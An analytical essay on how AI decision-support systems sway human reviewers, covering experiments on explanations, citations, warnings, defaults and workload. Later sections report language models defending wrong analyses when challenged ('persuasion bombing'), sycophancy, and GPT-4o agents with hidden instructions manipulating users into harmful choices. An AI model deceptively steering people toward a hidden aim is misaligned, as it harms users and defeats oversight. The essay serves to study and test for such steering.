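In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied cases where wrong advice leads people to overturn correct judgments. They asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with an explanation of how much each feature of the car had influenced it. The original AI was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input so that it was wrong in half of the cases shown.

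On average, people abandoned one correct answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of good advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up correct answers, once the researchers accounted for trust and responsibility. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with giving up more correct answers. In the statistical model, the direct effect was −0.255 and the effect through trust and responsibility was +0.428, for a total of +0.173, where positive values mean giving up more correct answers.

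This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the researchers randomised who received explanations but not how transparent people found the AI. They asked about transparency, trust and responsibility after the twelve tasks, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to make sense of what they had done.

The randomised comparison itself gives little evidence that explanations lead people to abandon correct answers. The reported correlation between the two is 0.105, or about 0.3 more abandoned answers per person, which could be chance with 200 participants. Perceived transparency had almost the same total association with corrected answers (+0.174) as with abandoned ones, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that explanations encourage reliance without helping people correct their mistakes. The experiment provides a plausible account of how explanations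 could mislead people, but doesn't establish whether these explanations did.

### Citations

A citation seems to offer what these explanations lacked, a source that readers can open and check. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used.

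Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences, hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and reminded physicians to rate the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

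Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without CORA to 82.6% with it. Of their 736 decisions, they corrected 110 that had been wrong and changed 23 from right to wrong. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA.

Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
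| Uptake of correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer mostly accepted it, whether or not it was right. They switched to it in 77% of the cases where it would have corrected them and 65% of those where it would have misled them. When they saw no support, the rates were 34% and 8%, so they could tell the two kinds of cases apart fairly well.

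That policy was more reasonable than the fall in resistance suggests. In the first column of the table, CORA was right in 121 cases and the physician in 23, so someone who always switched would have gained far more correct answers than they lost. Even with no supportive citation, CORA was right twice as often as the physician (50 cases to 25). Judging by the counts, CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of decisions across the whole study, about five percentage points more than the physicians with its help. But it is serious for a patient when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because of a misleading reference, and the average doesn't show how often that happens.

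Chanda and colleagues call the problem "grounding miscalibration", meaning that a source appears to support an answer more strongly than it does. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The researchers think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable, or already verified. They also cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in an AI's answers.

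The physician study doesn't establish that citations caused the fall in resistance, because all the physicians saw citations and the researchers did not randomise their quality. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated them more generously. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The interval for the 92% runs from 79% to 100%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

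The study probably makes citations look more helpful than they would be in practice, because it required physicians to rate every passage before they could continue and highlighted the relevant sentences for them. In a busy clinic, a doctor may see a row of references and open none of them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should show when their search found little, distinguish a source that proves an answer from one that only covers the same subject, and require a check before a user changes an answer.

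### Warnings

The simplest addition to advice is a notice that it may be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such notices in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled the ten that had one particular mix of colours. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

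In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

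| Experiment | What people read | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the risk of error instead of the accuracy. On average, the results favored "20% wrong" over "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that "20% wrong" helps more than saying nothing, though that difference was significant only in the second half of the work with the AI. An earlier study they cite, by Kim and Song, also found no difference between the two wordings.

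The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, which had 243 participants, the same warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. With or without the warning, people who had the AI made many times more errors than people who worked alone, even though the task only required looking at the colours.

The warning may have had a more lasting benefit. Some people kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers had switched the AI off, as if they had learned the mistake. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors after it was switched off than people who had never used it, while those who had read the warning did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this result is suggestive at best.

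General warnings do little because people may already know that the AI makes mistakes, and the warnings do not identify which recommendations to doubt. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, the closest of the three groups to the true rate of 17%. They also followed its wrong advice most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants in each of the two groups with the AI said they had noticed errors.

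None of the warnings in the first experiment made people worse at classifying the samples that the AI got right. That is encouraging, but people could classify those samples well without the AI, so ignoring it did them no harm. A warning could do more harm if it made a doctor distrust a correct AI on a hard case. An organisation should not count a warning as a safeguard until it has measured the effect on its own staff, even though the law may require one.

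### Labels that say "AI" or "human"

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review another grader's mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. Half of the teachers saw a label saying that a colleague had given the mark, and half saw one saying that an AI had. All of them saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient.

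The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points out.

| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points from fair | 1.58 points from fair |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points from fair | 1.81 points from fair |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought the mark came from an AI. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no significant difference.

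The label's effect was small compared with the errors teachers left in place under either label. Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but their marks were typically well over a point away from it, even when they thought a colleague had given the original mark. The experiment had no group that graded without seeing a mark, so we can't tell how much of this error came from anchoring on the original 5.

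Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, and in their statistical analysis they attribute most of the label's effect to how able the grader seemed. This seems to conflict with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark. The effect appeared stronger among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the researchers advise caution about comparing these groups.

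Doctors in Denmark, by contrast, gave a result less weight when it was labelled as coming from an AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a result from either an AI or a dipstick, a test strip for urine. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

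The two experiments may conflict because they made different comparisons. The Greek teachers compared an AI with a colleague, whereas the Danish physicians compared it with a test they had used for years. In each case, the label changed how much weight people gave to otherwise identical advice. As a result, the physicians neglected useful information and the teachers adjusted an unfair mark less.

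Sometimes a label has no measurable effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. Honesty is one good reason to tell people that advice comes from an AI, but a label does not reliably make them more critical. Megalokonomou makes a similar point about warnings in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, saying that people need to see how and when their judgment is likely to fail.

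### Testing for independent evidence

Before adding anything to the screen, a designer can ask how often it would appear beside correct advice and how often beside wrong advice. If it appears equally often beside both, it can't by itself help anyone tell them apart. The ratio of the two rates measures how informative it is:

odds that the advice is right, after seeing the element = odds before × P(element | right) / P(element | wrong).

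The figures from Bansal's beer reviews and Chanda's physicians are detailed enough to calculate this ratio. The calculation for the citations uses 192 questions, each rated by three physicians, and counts a question as supported if at least two of them found a supportive citation.

| Shown beside the advice | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the upper half of the AI's scores | 24 of 42 (57%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 4.6 |
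| A citation that physicians judged supportive | 143 of 168 (85%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1.9 |
| A fixed warning or an "AI" label | Always | Always | 1 |

These ratios are rough because each study had so few errors. Before anyone looked at the citations, the odds that CORA was right were 168 to 24, or 7 to 1. A supportive citation usefully raised them to 13 to 1. But nearly half of CORA's wrong answers also had a supportive citation, so having one did not justify dropping a well-founded diagnosis without further checking. A warning has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds and can help only if it prompts people to look at something more informative.

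The evidence must also be new to the person who sees it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is as likely as not, then notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds of disease rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI then flags the same scan. If the radiologist treats this as a second, independent finding of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI flagged the scan only because of the same shadow, the chance of disease is still 80%.

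Professionals make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as if they were independent, and also gave the predictions too little weight overall. Some of the Danish physicians saw the AI's result alongside a second result that repeated the same information, and they also failed to allow for the overlap.

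In Agarwal's experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did. When screen space is limited, a designer may therefore help more by showing such information than by explaining the AI's answer. In the benefits example, a chart might show that income contributed most to a refusal. The chart describes the system's calculation, so it would look the same if the system had read the wrong payslip. If the clerk could see the payslip, they could notice that it belongs to the applicant's former partner.

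Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effect of what sources say from the effect of merely showing them. It would pair correct and incorrect answers with sources that support them, sources that only cover the same topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. An organisation can run a smaller version by planting wrong recommendations and attaching a plausible but irrelevant source to some of them. If staff catch fewer of the errors that have a source, the citations are making the system's mistakes harder to find.

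## Rankings, defaults and persuasive conversation

The designer of a decision-support system may want a particular outcome, not just a good decision. A company that sells fraud-detection software may earn a fee for every claim an agency refuses, and the agency may want more refusals to save money. Either can steer a clerk towards refusing claims without saying anything false.

### The prosecutor and the judge

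In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how far true information can steer a careful decision-maker. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants only the right verdict. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must legally report the full result.

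With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a worse investigation, one that flags every guilty defendant and also flags 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

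When the judge sees a flag, she calculates

P(guilty | flag) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and convicts. When she sees no flag, she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and the model assumes that she convicts. The prosecutor could give her a positive reason to convict by flagging very slightly fewer innocent people.)

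The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicts in a share x of cases and thinks guilt at least 50% likely in each, then 0.5x can be at most 0.3, so x can be at most 0.6. The limit is lower for a stricter judge. If she convicted only at a probability of 0.9 or above, it would be 0.3/0.9, or 33%.

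This investigation does not make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is still right in 70 cases. But in the 30 cases she gets wrong, she now sends innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go.

The judge also never overrides the flag, and she is right not to. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that anything a persuader can achieve in their model, he can achieve by recommending actions that the other person always follows. A record with no overrides can therefore occur when the judge reasons perfectly but the person who designed the evidence has much of the effective authority.

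The model depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort the result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in several settings, including schools that choose how coarsely to grade and agencies that choose a procedure for rating hospitals. A vendor that fixes in advance which claims will be labelled "suspicious" is in much the same position. If it earns money from refusals, its best cut-off is the point where the label is just enough to convince the clerk to refuse.

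Real clerks are often worse off than the judge, who knows how the investigation works. A clerk who believes that 80% of "suspicious" claims are fraudulent will keep refusing them even if the true figure is 40%, so the 60% limit no longer applies. Publishing the error rates restores the limit, but the judge knew the error rates and still convicted 30 innocent people. She needed better evidence about the 60 flagged defendants. A clerk can sometimes get better evidence about a claim by asking for the score behind its label.

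### Filtering and order

Leaving options out can steer people even more strongly. In a hypothetical case, a hospital social worker has to place a patient in one of 12 care homes with a free bed. The company that runs the placement software also owns one of the homes. For any given patient, that home is equally likely to hold any rank from best to worst among the 12, and the social worker always chooses the best home she sees.

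| What the software shows | How often the company's home gets the patient |
|---|---|
| All 12 homes | 8% |
| The company's home and two others picked at random | 33% |
| The company's home and the two worst of the others | 83% |

In the last row, the social worker passes over the company's home only when it is one of the two worst for that patient. She makes no mistake about anything on her screen, and all of it may be true. These figures are calculated, not measured, and a social worker who knows the local homes would soon notice that good ones were missing, though a newcomer might not. A biased shortlist of job applicants works the same way.

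The company could also show all 12 homes and put its own first. If each home has a 50% chance of being acceptable for a given patient, and the social worker stops at the first acceptable one, the first home on the list gets 50% of patients, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. Moving from third place to first would quadruple a home's share. Few people read a list this mechanically, but anyone with a long queue of patients has a reason to stop early. When several options are acceptable, their order can decide which one is chosen, even if the reader would never accept a bad one.

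Ranking options by quality is useful because a reader who stops early still stops at a good one. But it is hard to tell a ranking based only on quality from one that also factors in the vendor's commission.

### Defaults and wording

Keeping a preselected option takes no action, while choosing another takes at least a click. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with people who wrote with an AI's suggestions. Many participants accepted text that they broadly agreed with, or didn't disagree with, even if it did not express their own thoughts. The paper suggests that the AI's text may have acted as a default because accepting it took the least effort. Some writers also treated the text as a template they could change later, which made accepting it feel less final.

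Experts also accept wrong suggestions when accepting is easy. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people labelling medical text could accept a suggested label with one click. The median participant accepted about 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. For a patient with a persistent cough, the system suggested the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Additional suggestions that marked the wrong stretch of text did not make people more suspicious of wrong labels. The researchers think the single click may explain why people differed so much. They did not compare it with a slower way of accepting, so the 20% doesn't measure the effect of the default alone.

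Wording can make an answer the default even when no option is preselected. "Does this applicant qualify?" and "Is there any reason to depart from refusal?" ask about the same file, but the second puts the burden of justification on a clerk who wants to approve. Wording may matter less than people expect, though. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the phrasings "20% wrong" and "80% correct".

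### The effort of disagreeing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of making it harder to disagree with an AI. The researchers asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The researchers had actually written the AI's answers. A randomly chosen half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

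People who had to type in a figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

People also rejected fewer right figures, and this effect was at least as large as the increase in accepted errors that Beck and colleagues emphasise. Accuracy covers only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. For accuracy to rise by two points while people accepted more errors, the share of right figures that they rejected must have fallen by roughly five points or more. Some people may have clicked "correct" to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for a better figure, found none, and realised that the AI's was right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

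Either way, having to type a little to disagree moved people towards the AI's answer. An honest designer has to weigh the risk of staff accepting wrong answers against the risk of their rejecting right ones. A designer who benefits from one outcome can exploit the effect, for example by letting staff refuse a claim with one click but requiring a paragraph of reasons to approve it. Overall accuracy might not change, so an audit that measured only accuracy could miss the shift. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI's answers are right and another group correct the wrong ones, so that nobody saves work by agreeing.

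The choice of reviewers also matters. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week before the task, those with more negative views were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. An organisation that wanted fewer challenges to its system's output could choose reviewers who view AI favourably.

The AI was right on the first three tables for half of the participants and wrong on all three for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Three tables may be too few to form a lasting impression, and Nourani's much smaller experiment had found that first impressions matter. It is therefore unclear whether a vendor gains by starting a demonstration with its easiest cases.

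People caught 82% of figures with confused digits or similar slips and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A designer who wanted to hide a bias would therefore put it in a definition rather than a number that anyone can look up.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Persuasion is a broad term in economics. Kamenica (2019) defines it as influencing people's behaviour by giving them information, rather than by changing their incentives or making an action easier. By this definition, both a prosecutor and a neutral expert who only answers a judge's questions persuade the judge.

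People who buy or regulate these systems need to distinguish between informing, persuasion and manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe persuasion as open guidance through arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden aim, often by exploiting someone's biases or emotional weaknesses. Informing can then mean giving people what they need for the decision without favouring an outcome.

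The placement software informs the social worker if it lists all 12 homes with their prices, distances and inspection results. It persuades her if it argues for one home and discloses that the company owns it. It manipulates her if it leaves out better homes and presents the list as complete.

A quick test for manipulation is whether the influence would survive if the person knew about it. The software fails this test, because the social worker would look elsewhere once she learned that it had removed the good homes. The prosecutor passes, because the judge knows everything about his method and still convicts. Disclosure can therefore stop manipulation and still leave the decision-maker without good evidence.

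Steering can also happen without bad intentions. A programmer may preselect "refuse" because it comes first in the database. The default affects applicants the same way whether or not the programmer meant to steer decisions, so a buyer should measure its effect before asking about motives.

### Checking a language model by arguing with it

A designer has to arrange a list or preselect a box before the user sees it, but a large language model can produce a new argument for each objection. This is a problem for anyone who checks the model's answers by questioning it.

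In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants who used a language model on a business problem and then tried to validate its output. When the consultants challenged an analysis, the model often produced more arguments for it instead of re-examining the analysis, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and some contained large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

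Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, while Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, report 72 consultants using GPT-4. The 72 may be a subset of the 244.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went too far in telling MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." Persuasive replies are a risk to human review, but only consultants giving up correct judgments would show that review had failed. The writer Downes also objects that the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. He points out that a student might also defend an analysis against a professor.

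His last point matters for testing newer models. A model should keep a correct answer however often someone challenges it, but it is at fault if it argues just as strongly for wrong answers. Sycophancy is the opposite fault, in which a model changes its answer to match what the user seems to want. An official who leans towards refusal then gets a well-written case for refusal and may mistake it for a second opinion.

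One test covers both faults. Take 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, raise a similar objection to each, and count how often the model keeps its answer:

| | Keeps correct answers | Keeps wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for nearly everything | 90 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Gives way to nearly everyone | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Responds to the evidence | 90 | 20 | 4.5 |

(The numbers are invented.) With the first two models, an official learns almost nothing when the answer stays the same after a challenge. The official would do better to leave the conversation and check the file or the statute.

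The consultants' study resembles professional work more closely than most research on persuasion by language models, because trained people were working on a task from their own field. Its main practical lesson for other professions is that questioning a model is not an independent check on it. Separate studies would have to measure how often caseworkers or doctors give in to the model.

### Agents with hidden aims

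Sabour and colleagues tested what happens when whoever sets up a language model gives it an aim users don't know about. They asked 233 people to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options in random order, one good and three harmful in different ways. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist or one with a low upfront price and an expensive subscription.

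Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with one of three agents based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The second agent had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation techniques.

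| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral agent and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the second, without explaining the difference.)

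Giving the agent a list of techniques made no significant difference to these choices. A hidden instruction was enough, so a vendor would not need expertise in psychology. The agent with the list mostly used pleasant methods. In the emotional scenarios, it used "pleasure induction", an appeal to good feelings, in 45.8% of its replies and guilt in 5.1%.

Most participants did not object, so a buyer would have had no warning from user satisfaction. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those with the second agent found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Only 13.2% of those with the second agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% for the third agent.

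The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to professional decisions. The purchases were imaginary, so a bad choice had no consequences, and the products had no brands or names to look up. The agents also had each participant's personality scores. A procurement officer has a budget, colleagues and other sources, and will have to explain the choice later. But an officer who relies on one assistant for both the recommendation and the facts about each supplier is in a position more like the participants'.

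### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on open persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000.

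| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they studied what the AI would have written in their place. They improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

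The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of similar length at a similar speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

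Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the content was false. At one minute per claim, checking a conversation with the unrestricted AI would take 37 minutes, and checking one with the restricted AI would take 12. Limiting the length of replies could therefore make checking more realistic, but it would not make the AI harmless, since the restricted version still persuaded people about as well as a coached champion.

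In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So the effect extends beyond survey answers to actual giving, although £1 is a very low stake.

Most of the influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about official decisions, because a judge who signs an order an hour after the conversation has already made the decision by the time the influence fades.

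Other differences make it hard to predict the effect on professionals. The participants were members of the public discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, and they had no file to consult and no duty to give reasons. Knowledge of the issue gave limited protection at best. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew relatively more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. The AI was also instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant would not be unless someone added that instruction. The experiments show that a deployer who did add it would have a very persuasive AI, at least in text and with strangers.

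### Checks a buyer can run

A buyer can look for steering by changing one part of the system at a time, preferably on closed files, and comparing the decisions.

The buyer can test whether order influences choices by shuffling options that have practically equal scores, which keeps the ranking accurate. Suppose staff choose among five such suppliers in 400 cases. If position has no influence, they should choose whichever supplier is listed first about 20% of the time, and chance will rarely raise that above 24%. If they choose it 35% of the time, being listed first adds about 15 percentage points, which makes the top position valuable for a vendor to sell.

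To test a default, the buyer needs three versions of the screen: one with "refuse" preselected, one with "approve" preselected and one with neither. If clerks refuse 46%, 30% and 38% of comparable applications respectively, at least 16 applicants in 100 get whichever outcome the designer preselected. The buyer should run the same kind of test on a button that accepts everything at once, and the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026) is a good model. Students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four flawed. Some could accept or reject them all together, while others had to decide on each one separately. Because half the suggestions were good and half were bad, this design can show whether the extra effort makes people accept less bad advice in particular or less advice of any kind.

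Filtering is harder for staff to notice, so the buyer has to test it by restoring what the system removed. One method is to add a randomly chosen excluded option, unmarked, to a shortlist of five. If the filter works well, staff will seldom choose the added option. If they choose it about one time in six, they are choosing it as often as the average option the system selected. For a label such as "suspicious", the buyer can show some staff the underlying score and check whether they still refuse the same claims.

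The most general check is to compare how often users of the system and similar non-users choose the option that benefits the vendor. This works even when nobody knows how the steering happens, and it is the best check for a conversational assistant, whose replies differ for every user. A few dozen independent decisions in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios, but detecting a shift from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 in each. Few buyers can run a test of that size, so the contract should also let them read the vendor's instructions to the model and require notice of every change.

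## Workload, incentives and law: conditions for a real power to disagree

A system with no hidden aim can still leave the person who signs with little practical power to overrule it. To disagree with a recommendation, a reviewer needs:

- time to examine the case
- information about it that does not come from the system
- enough skill at the task to judge what that information means
- permission to decide differently
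- good reason to expect that nobody will punish a reasonable override

Meeting only some of these conditions is not enough. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges beside the automated aid and were free to ignore its instructions, but they still followed about two thirds of the wrong ones. Skill at the task protects people better, as the studies of mammograms and wounds found. Training in AI may not substitute for that skill, since physicians who had completed such training still diagnosed less accurately when a language model's advice contained errors.

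Formal permission to disagree is the easiest condition to provide. Utah's judges are allowed to disregard their risk tool, and they depart from it in about half of cases. A benefits clerk may have the same permission but also have a daily quota and a manager who decides the clerk's bonus.

### From caseload to minutes per case

The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* summarises a study of hotels where an algorithm recommends room prices and a manager sets them. Using a large dataset of hotel prices, the researchers found that managers had difficulty adjusting prices because they received so many recommendations.

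Whether overload favours the system depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, a reviewer without time leaves the decision to the system. But good advice goes unused if an existing setting, such as a price, stays until the reviewer finds time to change it.

An organisation can work out how much checking its staffing allows. Let T be the minutes a clerk has for cases each day, N the number of cases, s the time it takes to open a case, accept the recommendation and record it, and t the extra time for an independent check. The clerk can then check

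k = (T − Ns) / t

cases a day. Suppose that breaks, calls and meetings leave six hours, or 360 minutes, for cases. Accepting a recommendation takes two minutes, and reading the file properly takes another 12. The system is wrong in 10% of cases, the clerk picks cases to check at random, and every check finds the error if there is one.

| Cases a day | Average minutes per case | Cases the clerk can check | System errors caught |
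|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.4 | 25 | All 2.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 of 6 |
| 120 | 3 | 10 | 1 of 12 |
| 180 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 18 |

A clerk with 60 cases a day spends an average of six minutes on each, which suggests a quick look at every file. A proper review takes 14 minutes, so the clerk can either review fewer than half the files properly or skim them all. Reviewing all 60 properly would take 840 minutes a day, the work of two and a third clerks. Doubling the caseload to 120 halves the number of errors the clerk catches and doubles the number the system makes.

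Clerks who can't check every file can catch more errors by choosing the right ones to check. In the earlier example of an informative confidence score, a fifth of the files contained about three quarters of the errors. A clerk with 60 cases and time to check 20 could check all 12 doubtful files and eight others, and catch nearly five of the six errors instead of the two expected from checking 20 files at random.

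These numbers are invented, and real checks miss some errors. An agency can estimate t by giving experienced staff closed files with known errors and timing how long they take to find them. If it sets a quota that leaves no time for such checks, it can't reasonably describe the clerk's signature as a review. Extra time makes a check possible but doesn't guarantee one. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment gave up correct answers as often without a countdown as with one.

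### What people have to answer for

Romeo and Conti found little evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Older flight experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for and whether they feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the first point in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not reduce errors in the same way. An office that holds clerks strictly accountable for the number of files they close may therefore give them no reason to check the system.

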